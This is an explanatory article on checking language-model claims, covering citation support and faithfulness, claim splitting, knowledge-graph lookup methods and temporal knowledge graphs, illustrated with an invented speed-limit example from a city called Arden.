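# Discourse Graphs, Temporal Knowledge Graphs and Causal Models for Verifying Language-Model Claims

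## What has to be checked in a model's claim

A large language model is a program that produces text, including answers to questions, after training on very large amounts of text. Many products built on these models search the web before answering and attach citations, which are links to the pages that are supposed to support the answer. Checking an answer means comparing each of its claims with evidence and reaching a verdict on each one. A claim is a statement in the output that a checker can judge on its own. Evidence is a source passage, record or result offered for or against a claim.

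Programs that check claims automatically usually return a label, such as "true" or "false", and little else. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found that the output generally doesn't record which document settled the question or what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. Without that record, a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer. Discourse graphs, temporal knowledge graphs, dependency records and causal graphs can keep parts of that record.

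In an invented example, a model writes in December 2025: "The limit in Arden's centre is 30 km/h, and lowering it cut injuries by 22%." The city of Arden lowered the limit from 50 to 30 km/h on 1 March 2024 and raised it to 40 km/h on 1 September 2025. Injuries averaged 18 a month in the year before the first change and 14 a month in the year after it. The model's sentence makes at least two claims, one about the limit and one about the effect of lowering it, and they need different checks.

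### Why a citation does not settle the matter

Models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so fluent prose is little evidence that a claim is true. A citation gives readers a source to check, but many don't open it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which people often did not follow the links, and others in which the presence of sources made people more confident in their answers. In their own survey of 1,000 American AI users, however, most people reported verifying responses at least some of the time.

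Checking a citation takes more than opening the link. Writing about health information, Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguish whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. A displayed citation often establishes only that the source exists, and not always reliably.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. A program extracted each cited sentence, fetched the linked page, and passed both to a language model acting as judge. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time. As the permitted number of tool calls (searches and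 similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A sentence that failed the check may still be true, because the judge gave the same score of zero whether the page contradicted the facts, the page never mentioned them, or the judge's verdict was uncertain.

Medical answers from language models also often cite sources that do not fully support them. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, now superseded, on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses lacked full support in the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

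A source can also support the sentence and still be a poor one to rely on. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored 761,495 citations from ten models and judged that 30.6% misrepresented the source, while 27.1% led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misrepresented its sources in 12.3%. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

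All these percentages depend heavily on the judge. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran the same outputs through five automatic checkers, which marked between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. On a separate test set with human labels, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported citations but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported citations but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. Much of the higher failure rate therefore came from strict checkers rejecting sound citations. Such a rate is hard to interpret without the name of the checker, and the figures of Onweller and colleagues are not directly comparable with those of Seo and colleagues because they were measured differently.

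### Support, time and assumptions

The first thing to check about a claim is what supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. One document states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best night-life. Given the first document, the verdict on "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is *supported*, and the verdict on "Munich is the capital of Germany" is *contradicted*. Given only the document about night-life, the verdict on either claim is *not settled*.

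The instructions for the automatic judge in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports written by models, include a label for partial support, which applies when a source supports one part of a claim but leaves another open. Splitting the claim into parts and judging each one on its own serves the same purpose. The instructions also require the judge to decide separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim holds given all the available evidence. The answers can differ, because another source may support a claim that the cited source does not.

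*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), a study of research agents, points out that a model can cite sources accurately and still draw on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. Such citations can mislead, and a checker who reads only the cited passages will not find the ones the model left out. Checking whether a claim is supported therefore has to include looking for evidence against it.

A claim also has to be checked for the time it refers to. A West German reference book from 1985 correctly names Bonn as the capital, which does not contradict a claim that Berlin is the capital today. The dates are easy to supply in this example, but models often leave them out, and the usual preparation of a claim for checking does not restore them. Kekatos and colleagues note that existing tools can replace a pronoun with the name it stands for, so that a sentence makes sense alone, without specifying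 the interval, population or measure that would make it checkable. The Arden sentence has all of these gaps. Its "is" gives no date beyond the month of writing, and "cut injuries by 22%" does not specify which months the model compared, whose injuries they were or how anyone counted them.

An assumption is a statement taken as given, on which a claim rests. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that the plain label "supported" hides assumptions. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and someone asks whether an animal sat on the mat, the answer "yes" rests on the indisputable assumption that a cat is an animal. Other assumptions are less certain. When they asked four commercial systems about a fictional company's revenue, one reply equated "revenue" with the "total revenue" in the source, which may not be what the person asking meant.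 The verb "cut" in the Arden sentence requires weightier assumptions because it makes the claim causal.

Sarkar and colleagues concede that almost any inference can be described as needing an unspoken premise, so a checker's list of assumptions could never be complete. A workable list must be limited to assumptions that someone could reasonably doubt and whose failure would change the verdict.

### Truth, support and faithfulness

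A claim is true if it matches the world and supported if a given body of evidence backs it up, so it can be one without the other. A model may state a correct fact but cite a page that does not contain it. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model may also cite a document accurately when the document itself is wrong, in which case the answer is false even though the citation is correct.

The first of these combinations is common in tests on long documents. In *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), models answered 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files and marked the region of the page that supported each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59.0 on a stricter measure that requires both the answer and the marked region to be right. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the scores were 85.9 and 17.5. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of marking a region on a page, a skill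 that has little to do with having read the right passage. Even so, the drop cannot be detected from a score for answers alone.

Faithfulness is a different matter again: it is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" and cites the document that names Berlin as the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have known the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, a pattern that Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The claim is true and the citation supports it in both cases, and the printed words are identical. On their definition a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

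- the cited document was among those the model had retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by taking short phrases for which a model had given citations, such as "Emperor penguin", and appending them to other documents without any factual context. They then asked the questions again. The model, Cohere's Command R+, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had rated relevant but had not cited before. They tested only one model, from 2024, and assumed that inserting a document does not otherwise change how the model reaches its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify.

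In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) later examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how the model's tendency to begin a citation changed. This tendency depended heavily on whether the document also mentioned the subject named in the question, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences. The study covered one small model answering one-fact questions, so it cannot show how current large systems cite, but it shows that a citation can come from a process running alongside the one that produced the answer.

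A cruder test needs no access to the model's internals. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores answer correctness and citation match separately, then removes one document at a time to see whether the answer or the citations change. A change is evidence that the document influenced the output, but a lack of change is harder to interpret, because a model that could have answered from memory will give the same answer without the document even if it used the document the first time.

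The same doubt applies to a reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. For example, the logic of "Document 1 names Berlin, so the answer is Berlin" is sound whether or not the trace is faithful. The trace is faithful if the document led the model to the answer, and unfaithful if the model had already settled on Berlin.

This literature also uses "faithfulness" in a second sense, which causes some confusion. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of question answering in modern Greek, defines it as whether the supplied text supports every claim in the response, and Goo and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" similarly. This is support, which a checker can assess from the answer and the sources, whereas assessing faithfulness in the causal sense requires some evidence about the model.

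### Claims as graphs

A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. Each node stands for a thing, such as Berlin, and each edge stands for a relation between two things, such as "is the capital of". Two nodes and the edge between them form a triple, a statement written as subject, relation and object, such as (Berlin, is the capital of, Germany). A knowledge graph is a store of such triples. If it also holds (Germany, is a member of, the European Union), a program can follow the edges from Berlin to the European Union and conclude that Berlin is the capital of a member state, even though this fact isn't in any single triple.

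To be checked, a triple needs provenance, a record of where the statement came from and what was done to it. The record might give the source document and sentence, the date a program extracted the triple, and the name of the person who later corrected it. *AI tools for collective epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that would let anyone who sees a claim call up this kind of history immediately. Provenance makes errors easier to trace, but a statement with a complete history can still be false.

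No knowledge graph is complete, so a checker also needs a rule for missing information. Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from the graph is unknown, not false. For example, a graph that lists no mayor for Berlin does not show that Berlin has no mayor. *CiteAnchor* (2026), a system for detecting invented references, applies the same rule to library records. If a record omits the year of publication, it can neither confirm nor refute the year in the reference. A checker can return the verdict *contradicted* only if it finds a statement that conflicts with the claim. If the relevant information is missing, the verdict is *not settled*.

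A bare triple cannot record a date, opposing evidence or the assumptions behind it, and the four structures add these in different ways. A discourse graph links questions, claims and evidence by relations such as "supports" and "opposes", so a checker can find what counts for and against a claim. A temporal knowledge graph records when each statement is true. A dependency record links a claim to the statements it rests on, so a checker can find which claims to reconsider when one of those statements fails. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which others, and it shows what one must assume before attributing a difference in the data to a cause.

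## Turning sentences into graph statements and looking them up

To check a sentence against a knowledge graph, a program has to turn it into something the graph could contain. It splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, identifies the entities, finds the relation that matches the wording, retrieves the triples around those entities, and gives a verdict. An error at any step carries over into the later ones. If each of the six steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all six would succeed for about 74% of claims. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the whole process and found that a model's accuracy on ready-made claims could differ considerably from its performance from start to finish.

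### Splitting the text into claims

Some sentences don't need checking. The annotation rules in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) exclude opinions and obvious facts, such as the sun rising in the east. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long answers, also filters out commands and phrases that only guide the reader through the text. Both halves of the Arden sentence make factual claims that someone could reasonably doubt, so both need checking.

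*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim should be impossible to split further without losing meaning, contain enough information to avoid ambiguity, and be worth verifying. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because every split removes some context.

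The Arden sentence divides naturally at "and". The first part, "The limit in Arden's centre is 30 km/h", makes sense alone. A reader who sees only the second part, "lowering it cut injuries by 22%", can't tell what "it" is, so the claim becomes "Lowering the speed limit in Arden's centre cut injuries by 22%."

The order of these operations matters. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model select a verifiable sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, identify the relationships between its parts, and only then split it. The model therefore replaces pronouns while it still has the whole sentence. It can also stop and return "Cannot be decontextualized", which is better than guessing what "it" means and checking a different claim.

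A worked example in the splitting prompt of *DecMetrics* (2025) starts from a sentence about someone called Ash, who is known for playing a wide range of characters. The prompt presents one resulting claim, "The range includes quirky and offbeat roles," as self-contained. But the claim doesn't mention Ash, so a checker could not tell whose range to look up.

Another option is to give the checker the whole answer and let it work out what each claim refers to. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* with 1,913 Japanese claims taken from models' answers. All four open models scored lower when they also received the original question and the rest of the answer, which suggests that context meant to clarify a claim can distract the model judging it.

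### How fine the split should be

Splitting a claim too finely can make it look supported when it is unproven. Suppose a program divides the Arden injury claim into "Arden lowered the limit", "injuries fell" and "the fall was 22%". The city's figures support all three, since injuries went from 18 a month to 14. A common rule, which *MiniCheck* (2024) applied in its splitting experiment, is to accept a claim if the evidence supports every part. The injury claim passes under that rule because the split removed the word "cut", and with it the claim that the lower limit caused the fall.

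Splitting a sentence too coarsely hides which part of it is wrong. If the checker treats the whole Arden sentence as one claim, the wrong speed limit alone makes the verdict *contradicted*. A reader might then assume that the injury figure is wrong too, when the checker may never have checked it.

The evidence on splitting claims is mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites two systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, whose results improved with fine splitting, and other work in which excessive splitting did harm. In the *MiniCheck* experiment, most claims broke into two to four parts. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed and specialised checkers sometimes did better and sometimes worse, while time and cost rose two to four times. Those models are now old, but model quality isn't the only difficulty. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for deciding whether a split preserves the truth of the original claim,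 so a program has no firm way to test its own splits.

*ElementCheck* avoids the problem by keeping each sentence whole. It selects the sentences worth checking, extracts the elements of each one, retrieves evidence, and then verifies the sentence with a procedure that accounts for its complexity. The argument for this design is that a sentence worth checking usually contains enough information for a verdict, and that its meaning already includes that of any smaller claims. The checker also keeps the original wording, including words such as "cut". The drawback is that a sentence that may be half right gets a single verdict, unless the checker also reports which element failed.

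A reasonable compromise is to split where the parts could be true or false independently, and to keep together parts joined by a cause, a condition or a comparison. Similarly, under the annotation rules in *Factcheck-Bench*, annotators should keep two sentences together if they depend strongly on each other.

### Matching words to entities and relations

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, identifies every entity and relation by a code because names are ambiguous. "Arden" could be a city, a forest or a surname, so the program has to pick the right code before it can look anything up.

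*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SHARP, which looks up a name in the graph by first searching for an exact match. If that fails, a small language model converts the names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and SHARP takes the closest match. SHARP can then look up the graph's schema, which describes what each relation means and what types of thing it can join. A relation for speed limits, for instance, would take a road or an area as its subject and a speed as its object.

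Relations are often harder to match than entities, because everyday wording is vaguer than the wording in a database. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Aaron Boogaard was from Canada where one of the languages spoken is French". An earlier system, PGR, used GPT-4o to write a short query program for this claim. The program could not match "from" to a valid path through the graph, so the query failed.

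Li and colleagues' DARE system works in the opposite order. It fetches every triple attached to the entities in the claim, and a language model then selects the relevant ones. The model can therefore choose only relations that exist in the graph. One drawback is that a well-connected entity may have thousands of triples to sort through.

Mistakes at this stage are still common. On one set of 1,000 Wikidata triples, SHARP made 63 errors, including 14 from identifying the wrong entity and 11 from reading a relation too broadly or too narrowly. SHARP started from triples, so these figures exclude errors in turning sentences into triples.

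The first Arden claim becomes (Arden centre, speed limit, 30 km/h). The second has no obvious equivalent triple. A program could write (lower speed limit, reduced, injuries), but few graphs have a relation for one event reducing another, and the triple has no place for the 22%.

### What a triple leaves out

A poorly written program could lose details other than percentages. For example, it could reduce each of the following sentences to the same triple, (Arden centre, speed limit, 30 km/h).

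| Detail lost | Sentence | How the triple differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The limit in Arden's centre may be 30 km/h." | It states a possibility as a fact. |
| Quantity | "The limit is 30 km/h on 80% of the streets in Arden's centre." | It covers every street. |
| Attribution | "The mayor says the limit in Arden's centre is 30 km/h." | It drops the mayor, whose statement could be wrong even if the sentence is true. |
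| Negation | "The limit in Arden's centre is not 30 km/h." | It states the opposite. |
| Condition | "The limit in Arden's centre is 30 km/h during school hours." | It applies at all hours. |

Graphs can hold more than triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata lets editors add qualifiers to a statement, which are extra fields such as a start date. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) processed 1.7 billion Wikidata statements and found that 36% had at least one qualifier. Wikidata also gives each statement a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. A program that reads only the triple ignores the qualifiers and rank, and may rely on a statement that editors have marked as deprecated.

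Another remedy is to translate the claim into a logical formula, which can express "not", "all" and "at least three". Kekatos and colleagues describe a dataset that pairs 43,821 claims with such formulas, including some for counting and comparison. They also report that VeriFin, which checks financial claims by formal arithmetic, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. But a proof applies only to the formula, so a program that mistranslates the original sentence can produce a valid proof of a different claim.

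### Looking for a path

The simplest lookup asks whether the exact triple is in the graph. If it isn't, the program can look for an indirect connection. Path scores rest on the idea that the subject and object of a true statement tend to be connected by short and specific routes. A typical score for one path is

score = 1 / (1 + Σ log k)

where k is the number of edges at a node and the sum runs over the nodes between the two ends. A direct edge has no nodes in between and scores 1. A path through one node with 10 edges scores 0.30, and a path through one node with 10,000 edges scores 0.10, because almost anything can be linked through a node that popular. The program takes the best-scoring path as its measure of the claim.

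The score measures how closely two things are connected, not whether a particular statement about them is true. For example, the graph might link Arden to a neighbouring town, Belmont, whose limit is 30 km/h. The path from Arden's centre through Arden and Belmont to 30 km/h then raises the score of the Arden claim, even though that limit is Belmont's. Some other methods in the survey by Kekatos and colleagues learn which sequences of relations separate true statements from false ones. Others combine many paths by treating the graph as a network of pipes and measuring how much could flow through it.

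Longer chains of inference are also less reliable. FactNet includes links that a program drew between facts by following fixed rules. When Shen and colleagues had people check 3,000 of these links, 95.3% of the direct links were correct, compared with 91.8% of those derived in one further step and 88.2% of those derived in two.

A language model can instead explore the graph over several rounds and decide which connections are relevant. DARE does so as follows:

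1. It retrieves the triples attached to the entities in the claim and keeps the most relevant.
2. It argues for the claim and against it, and gives each case a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. It keeps the highest score that each side has reached in any round. If the two differ by at least 0.5, it gives a verdict.
4. Otherwise it adds the entities it has just found and starts again, for up to five rounds.

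For the claim about Aaron Boogaard, DARE found in the first round that he was born in Canada but found nothing about languages. The scores were 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. DARE then added Canada to its list of entities and found a triple giving French as one of Canada's languages. The scores changed to 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and DARE accepted the claim.

The third step has a weakness when the evidence conflicts. DARE keeps the highest score for each side, so neither score can fall. If both rise above 0.5, the difference between them can no longer reach 0.5, however much evidence later rounds add. DARE then runs until its last round and gives a verdict anyway.

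### Missing statements and conflicting ones

Fact-checking programs often ignore the open-world assumption and treat a missing statement as a false one. Kekatos and colleagues note that researchers routinely read a low path score as a sign that a claim is false. When PGR's query about Aaron Boogaard failed, the system returned "false", although it had found nothing against the claim. DARE made a milder version of this mistake in its first round, when part of the score against the claim came from not yet having found the language triple.

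Negated claims make this mistake even easier. According to Li and colleagues, systems that write query programs tend to translate "not" into a check that an edge is missing. The claim "Berlin has no mayor" would then be judged true whenever the graph omitted the mayor. In their test, DARE judged 88.9% of negated claims correctly, compared with 81.2% for PGR.

A resource may also have gaps because the program that built it missed something. FactNet links Wikidata statements to the Wikipedia passages that express them. Shen and colleagues estimate that their program missed 24% of the links it should have found, most often because the article's wording was different. For the languages with the smallest Wikipedias, it missed 36%.

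A different value in the graph can refute a claim only if the relation allows one value at a time. A stretch of road normally has one general speed limit, so a stored limit of 40 km/h contradicts a claim of 30 km/h for that road at the same time. But a country can have several official languages, so a stored triple that gives English as an official language of Canada does not contradict a claim that French is one. DARE prompts the model to give a high score against the claim whenever the graph shows a different object from the one claimed, regardless of whether the relation allows several values.

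A checker also has to make sure that two values really differ before treating them as a conflict. For example, speed limits of 30 km/h and 18.6 mph are the same. FactNet converts units or rounds dates only where a written policy permits it, and records each change. It then flags a possible conflict when a relation that should have one value has two, or when the periods of two incompatible statements overlap. Human reviewers judged 74.2% of the flags correct, and Shen and colleagues recommend using them to decide what to review, not as proof of a contradiction.

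Rules about types can refute a claim without a conflicting value to compare it with. SHARP rejected a triple that placed Kemp's thicket rat in *Gliricidia*, because an animal can't belong to a plant genus. Formal reasoning programs can also identify the smallest set of statements that cannot all be true, so an editor knows where to look. Faster programs trained to imitate them agree with them about 95% of the time, but Kekatos and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee consistency.

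If the graph records values without dates, it can give the wrong verdict on the Arden claim. Suppose it keeps every limit the centre has had: 50, 30 and 40 km/h. A program that looks for an exact match finds 30 and returns *supported*, while a program that applies the one-value rule finds 40 and returns *contradicted*. The graph also appears to contradict itself, although all three statements were true at some point. If the graph keeps only the latest value it received, the verdict depends on when someone last updated it. A graph updated after September 2025 contains 40 km/h and gives the right verdict, *contradicted*, but one that nobody has updated since 2024 contains 30 km/h and gives the wrong verdict, *supported*. The graph contains nothing relevant to the injury claim, so the verdict on that claim is *not settled*.

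### How accurate the systems are

Li and colleagues tested DARE on FactKG, a set of claims based on DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. They also used Fact-FOLX-KG, whose claims involve counting and comparison. Ma and colleagues tested SHARP on three samples of 1,000 triples from each of two graphs, FB15K-237 (from the older database Freebase) and Wikidata5M-Ind (from Wikidata). Shen and colleagues built a multilingual fact-checking test from FactNet. The rows below are not comparable because the tests use different data and tasks.

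| Study | Test | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FactKG, 9,041 claims | 88.1% | 86.8%, PGR with GPT-4o |
| Li and colleagues | Fact-FOLX-KG | 79.3% | 72.5%, GEAR, a network trained for the task |
| Ma and colleagues | FB15K-237 | 87.1% | 83.0%, KGValidator, based on a language model |
| Ma and colleagues | Wikidata5M-Ind | 93.6% | 80.8%, a language model sampled repeatedly |
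| Shen and colleagues | FactNet claims | 70.1%, search by meaning | 65.4%, search by keyword |

DARE ran on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, so its narrow lead on FactKG is a good result. PGR did better on claims that join several facts, with 90.0% against DARE's 87.6%. DARE was weakest on claims that require following a chain of triples, at 77.3%. It also lost its lead when limited to three rounds instead of five, which lowered its accuracy to 80.6%, well below PGR's.

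The most important part of DARE was the argument against the claim. When Li and colleagues had the model assess the evidence from one side only, accuracy fell by almost 25 points to 63.2%, because the model accepted too many false claims. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored higher (65.2%) after training on FactKG claims without any evidence, so some FactKG answers can evidently be guessed from the wording.

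A method that does well on one test may do poorly on another. PGR with GPT-4o fell from 86.8% on FactKG to 44.8% on Fact-FOLX-KG, which is worse than guessing at random between the two labels. DARE fell by about nine points.

The results also don't isolate what the graph contributed. DARE's prompt instructs the model to rely on its own knowledge if the retrieved triples are irrelevant, so some correct verdicts may not have depended on the graph. SHARP could use Wikipedia and web search as well as the graph. Ma and colleagues removed the triple under test from the graph's query results, which makes the task harder than a plain lookup, but they could not remove it from the model's memory or from the web. SHARP's accuracy fell to 78.4% on FB15K-237 and 83.7% on Wikidata5M-Ind without its graph tools, and to 75.7% and 80.5% without Wikipedia and web search.

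A correct verdict can also come with poor evidence. Ma and colleagues examined 100 triples that SHARP had judged correctly and found that the evidence it gave supported the verdict in only 84. The other 16 still count as correct in the accuracy score. Kekatos and colleagues see this as a general gap in the field's tests, which score a system that derives its verdict from evidence the same as one that predicts the same label without it.

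### What the test sets leave out

Researchers built all of these tests largely from the graphs, which makes them easier than checking what a model writes. FactKG contains 108,764 claims, about 60% of them casual sentences generated by a model. Each claim comes with a list of the DBpedia entities it mentions, so the test is little evidence of whether a system could identify them itself. Every claim is either supported or refuted, and a system that correctly answered *not settled* would get no credit. SHARP also had to choose between true and false. Ma and colleagues recommend that a deployed system abstain when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, but their test could not measure how well a system would do this. The FactNet test includes a label for insufficient evidence.

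Ma and colleagues made the false triples in the SHARP tests by replacing one entity in a true triple with another of the same type, then checking by hand that the result was false. Real errors are often more subtle. For example, a speed limit of 30 km/h for Arden's centre is out of date in December 2025, but old web pages still support it. A random replacement might produce a limit of 70 km/h, which would be easier to reject because it would have no such support.

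Half of the triples in each SHARP sample are false, but the share should be much smaller in a real graph. Suppose a checker is right 87% of the time on both true and false triples, and 5% of the triples in a graph are false. For every 1,000 triples, it would correctly reject about 44 false ones and wrongly reject about 124 true ones. Only about a quarter of the rejected triples would be false, so someone would have to review them before deleting any.

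Claims from real answers tend to be harder to check than generated ones because they include hedges, vague wording and facts that no graph contains. The benchmark by Niwa and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, because its claims come from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. It checks them against selected web sources instead of a graph, and scores fell when models had to find the relevant passage in longer documents or across several documents. Each label applies at a stated reference time, so a claim that was true last year can be correctly labelled false today.

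## Checking when a claim was true

The undated graph of Arden contains three speed limits, so a program has no basis for choosing between them. Adding dates removes the conflict because the city never had two limits at once.

### Adding dates to a triple

The simplest addition is a single date, as in (Arden centre, speed limit, 30 km/h, 1 March 2024). One date is enough for an event such as a birth. A speed limit lasts, though, and the date it began doesn't show whether it still applied in December 2025. A temporal knowledge graph can therefore store a start and an end for each statement:

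| Limit in Arden's centre | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | unknown | 1 March 2024 |
| 30 km/h | 1 March 2024 | 1 September 2025 |
| 40 km/h | 1 September 2025 | none yet |

The time from start to end is the statement's valid time, the period when it is true in the world. The graph also needs a rule for whether that period includes the start and end days. In this table it includes the start day but not the end day, so only one limit applies on 1 September 2025.

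Dates also narrow the one-value rule for speed limits, so 30 and 40 km/h conflict only if their valid times overlap. Database designers call this rule a temporal functional dependency. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a table of national leaders. A country and a role determine one name at any given time, though the name changes over the years. The owner of the database has to declare which relations follow the rule.

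### The check, step by step

To check a claim against dated statements, a program can proceed as follows:

1. It finds the time the claim refers to, using any dates in the text, the tense of the verb and the date of writing.
2. It selects the statements with the same subject and relation whose valid time includes that time.
3. It compares the values. A matching value gives *supported*. A different value gives *contradicted* if the relation allows only one value at a time. Otherwise the verdict is *not settled*.
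4. It returns the verdict with the valid time of the statement that decided it.

In the second step, a statement with start s and end e is valid at time t if s ≤ t < e. If e is empty, the program checks only that s ≤ t.

The model wrote "is" in December 2025, so its claim about Arden refers to that month. The only limit valid then is 40 km/h, so the program returns *contradicted*, along with that limit and its start date, 1 September 2025. For the claim "The limit was 30 km/h in June 2024", it returns *supported*, with a valid time of 1 March 2024 to 1 September 2025. These results show that the model's figure is out of date, which suggests that it came from an old source rather than being invented.

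Checking a claim about a period requires comparing that period with a statement's valid time. "The limit was 30 km/h throughout 2024" is false, because the limit was 50 km/h in January and February. The year 2024 overlaps the valid time of the 30 km/h statement but doesn't lie inside it. Kim and colleagues use James Allen's standard list, published in 1983, of 13 ways two periods can relate. For example, one period can end before the other begins, end exactly when the other begins, or contain the other. A program can test for each relation by comparing start and end dates.

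Dates also help check part of the injury claim. If the graph gives the period that each monthly average covers, a program can confirm that injuries fell by 22% from the year before the change to the year after it, but this doesn't settle whether the change caused the fall.

### When the world changed and when the record did

Suppose the people who maintain the graph enter the September change only on 15 October 2025. For six weeks the graph contains the wrong current limit. Working out later what happened requires a second kind of time. Recorded time is the period during which a database holds a statement as current. If the staff entered the 2024 change on the day it took effect, the graph eventually contains these rows:

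| Limit | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | from 1 March 2024, no end | 1 March 2024 to 15 October 2025 |
| 30 km/h | 1 March 2024 to 1 September 2025 | from 15 October 2025 |
| 40 km/h | from 1 September 2025, no end | from 15 October 2025 |

On 1 October, a program checking "The limit in Arden's centre is 30 km/h" has only the first row, so it returns *supported*. The verdict is wrong, although it follows from that row. If the program runs again on 16 October and checks the same claim about 1 October, it uses the other two rows and returns *contradicted*.

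If the graph kept only valid time, the correction would overwrite the first row. Someone who later reviewed the verdict of 1 October would find data that contradicted it and might blame the program. If the graph kept only recorded time, the change would appear to have happened on 15 October, and a claim that the limit was 30 km/h on 20 September would wrongly pass. If the graph keeps both times, a program can look up both the limit on 1 October (40 km/h) and the limit the graph listed on that date (30 km/h).

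Recorded time shows only when one database stored a fact, so it doesn't show what people could have known. Arden may have announced the change in August. A checker needs to know when sources appeared to judge whether a writer should have known about the change on 1 October.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applies this kind of rule to tests in which language models predict past events. Each test question has a cutoff date, and evidence breaks the rule if its source is dated after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie point out that a fact can be allowed under one cutoff but not another, so deleting facts from the model would not solve the problem. They instead trained two models to select evidence by date, which reduced leakage of later knowledge from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. By the same rule, a notice dated 15 October can prove that an answer written on 1 October was false, but not that the writer was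 careless.

### Predicting missing dates

Many Wikidata statements have no start or end date to check, though plenty of them, such as places of birth, don't need one.

*TemporalFC* (Qudus, Röder and colleagues, 2023) takes a complete triple with no date and predicts the single year in which the triple is most plausible. Its inputs include embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned in advance, that represent entities and relations. A single year suits an event better than a lasting state. For example, Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017, so an answer of "2012" would be correct without showing when he took office or left.

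Qamar, Qudus and colleagues, in *RANGEFC*, predict a start year and an end year. Some of them had also worked on TemporalFC. Their program, RangeFC, works as follows:

1. It joins the embeddings of the subject, relation and object.
2. It passes them to three of five small networks, chosen partly by the relation, because terms of office and the lifetimes of companies follow different patterns.
3. It scores every calendar year as a possible start and as a possible end, and takes the best of each. If the end comes before the start, it moves the end to the start year.

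During training, a second part of the network also estimates the two years as continuous numbers, and the program penalises disagreement between the two parts. When Qamar and colleagues removed the second part, prediction quality fell by almost half.

They measure quality by overlap:

overlap = years in both intervals / years from the earlier start to the later end

If the intervals don't overlap, the score is 0. Obama's presidency ran from 2009 to 2017, which is nine years when both end years count. A prediction of 2010 to 2016 shares seven of those years, so it scores 7/9, or 0.78.

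The data are 134,037 Wikidata statements of five types, including over 100,000 about organisations. For comparison, Qamar and colleagues ran TemporalFC twice on each triple, once for the start and once for the end. The results on 13,405 test statements were mixed:

| Program | Average overlap | Average error, start | Average error, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TemporalFC | 0.624 | 12.1 years | 28.7 years |
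| RangeFC | 0.661 | 18.9 years | 21.4 years |

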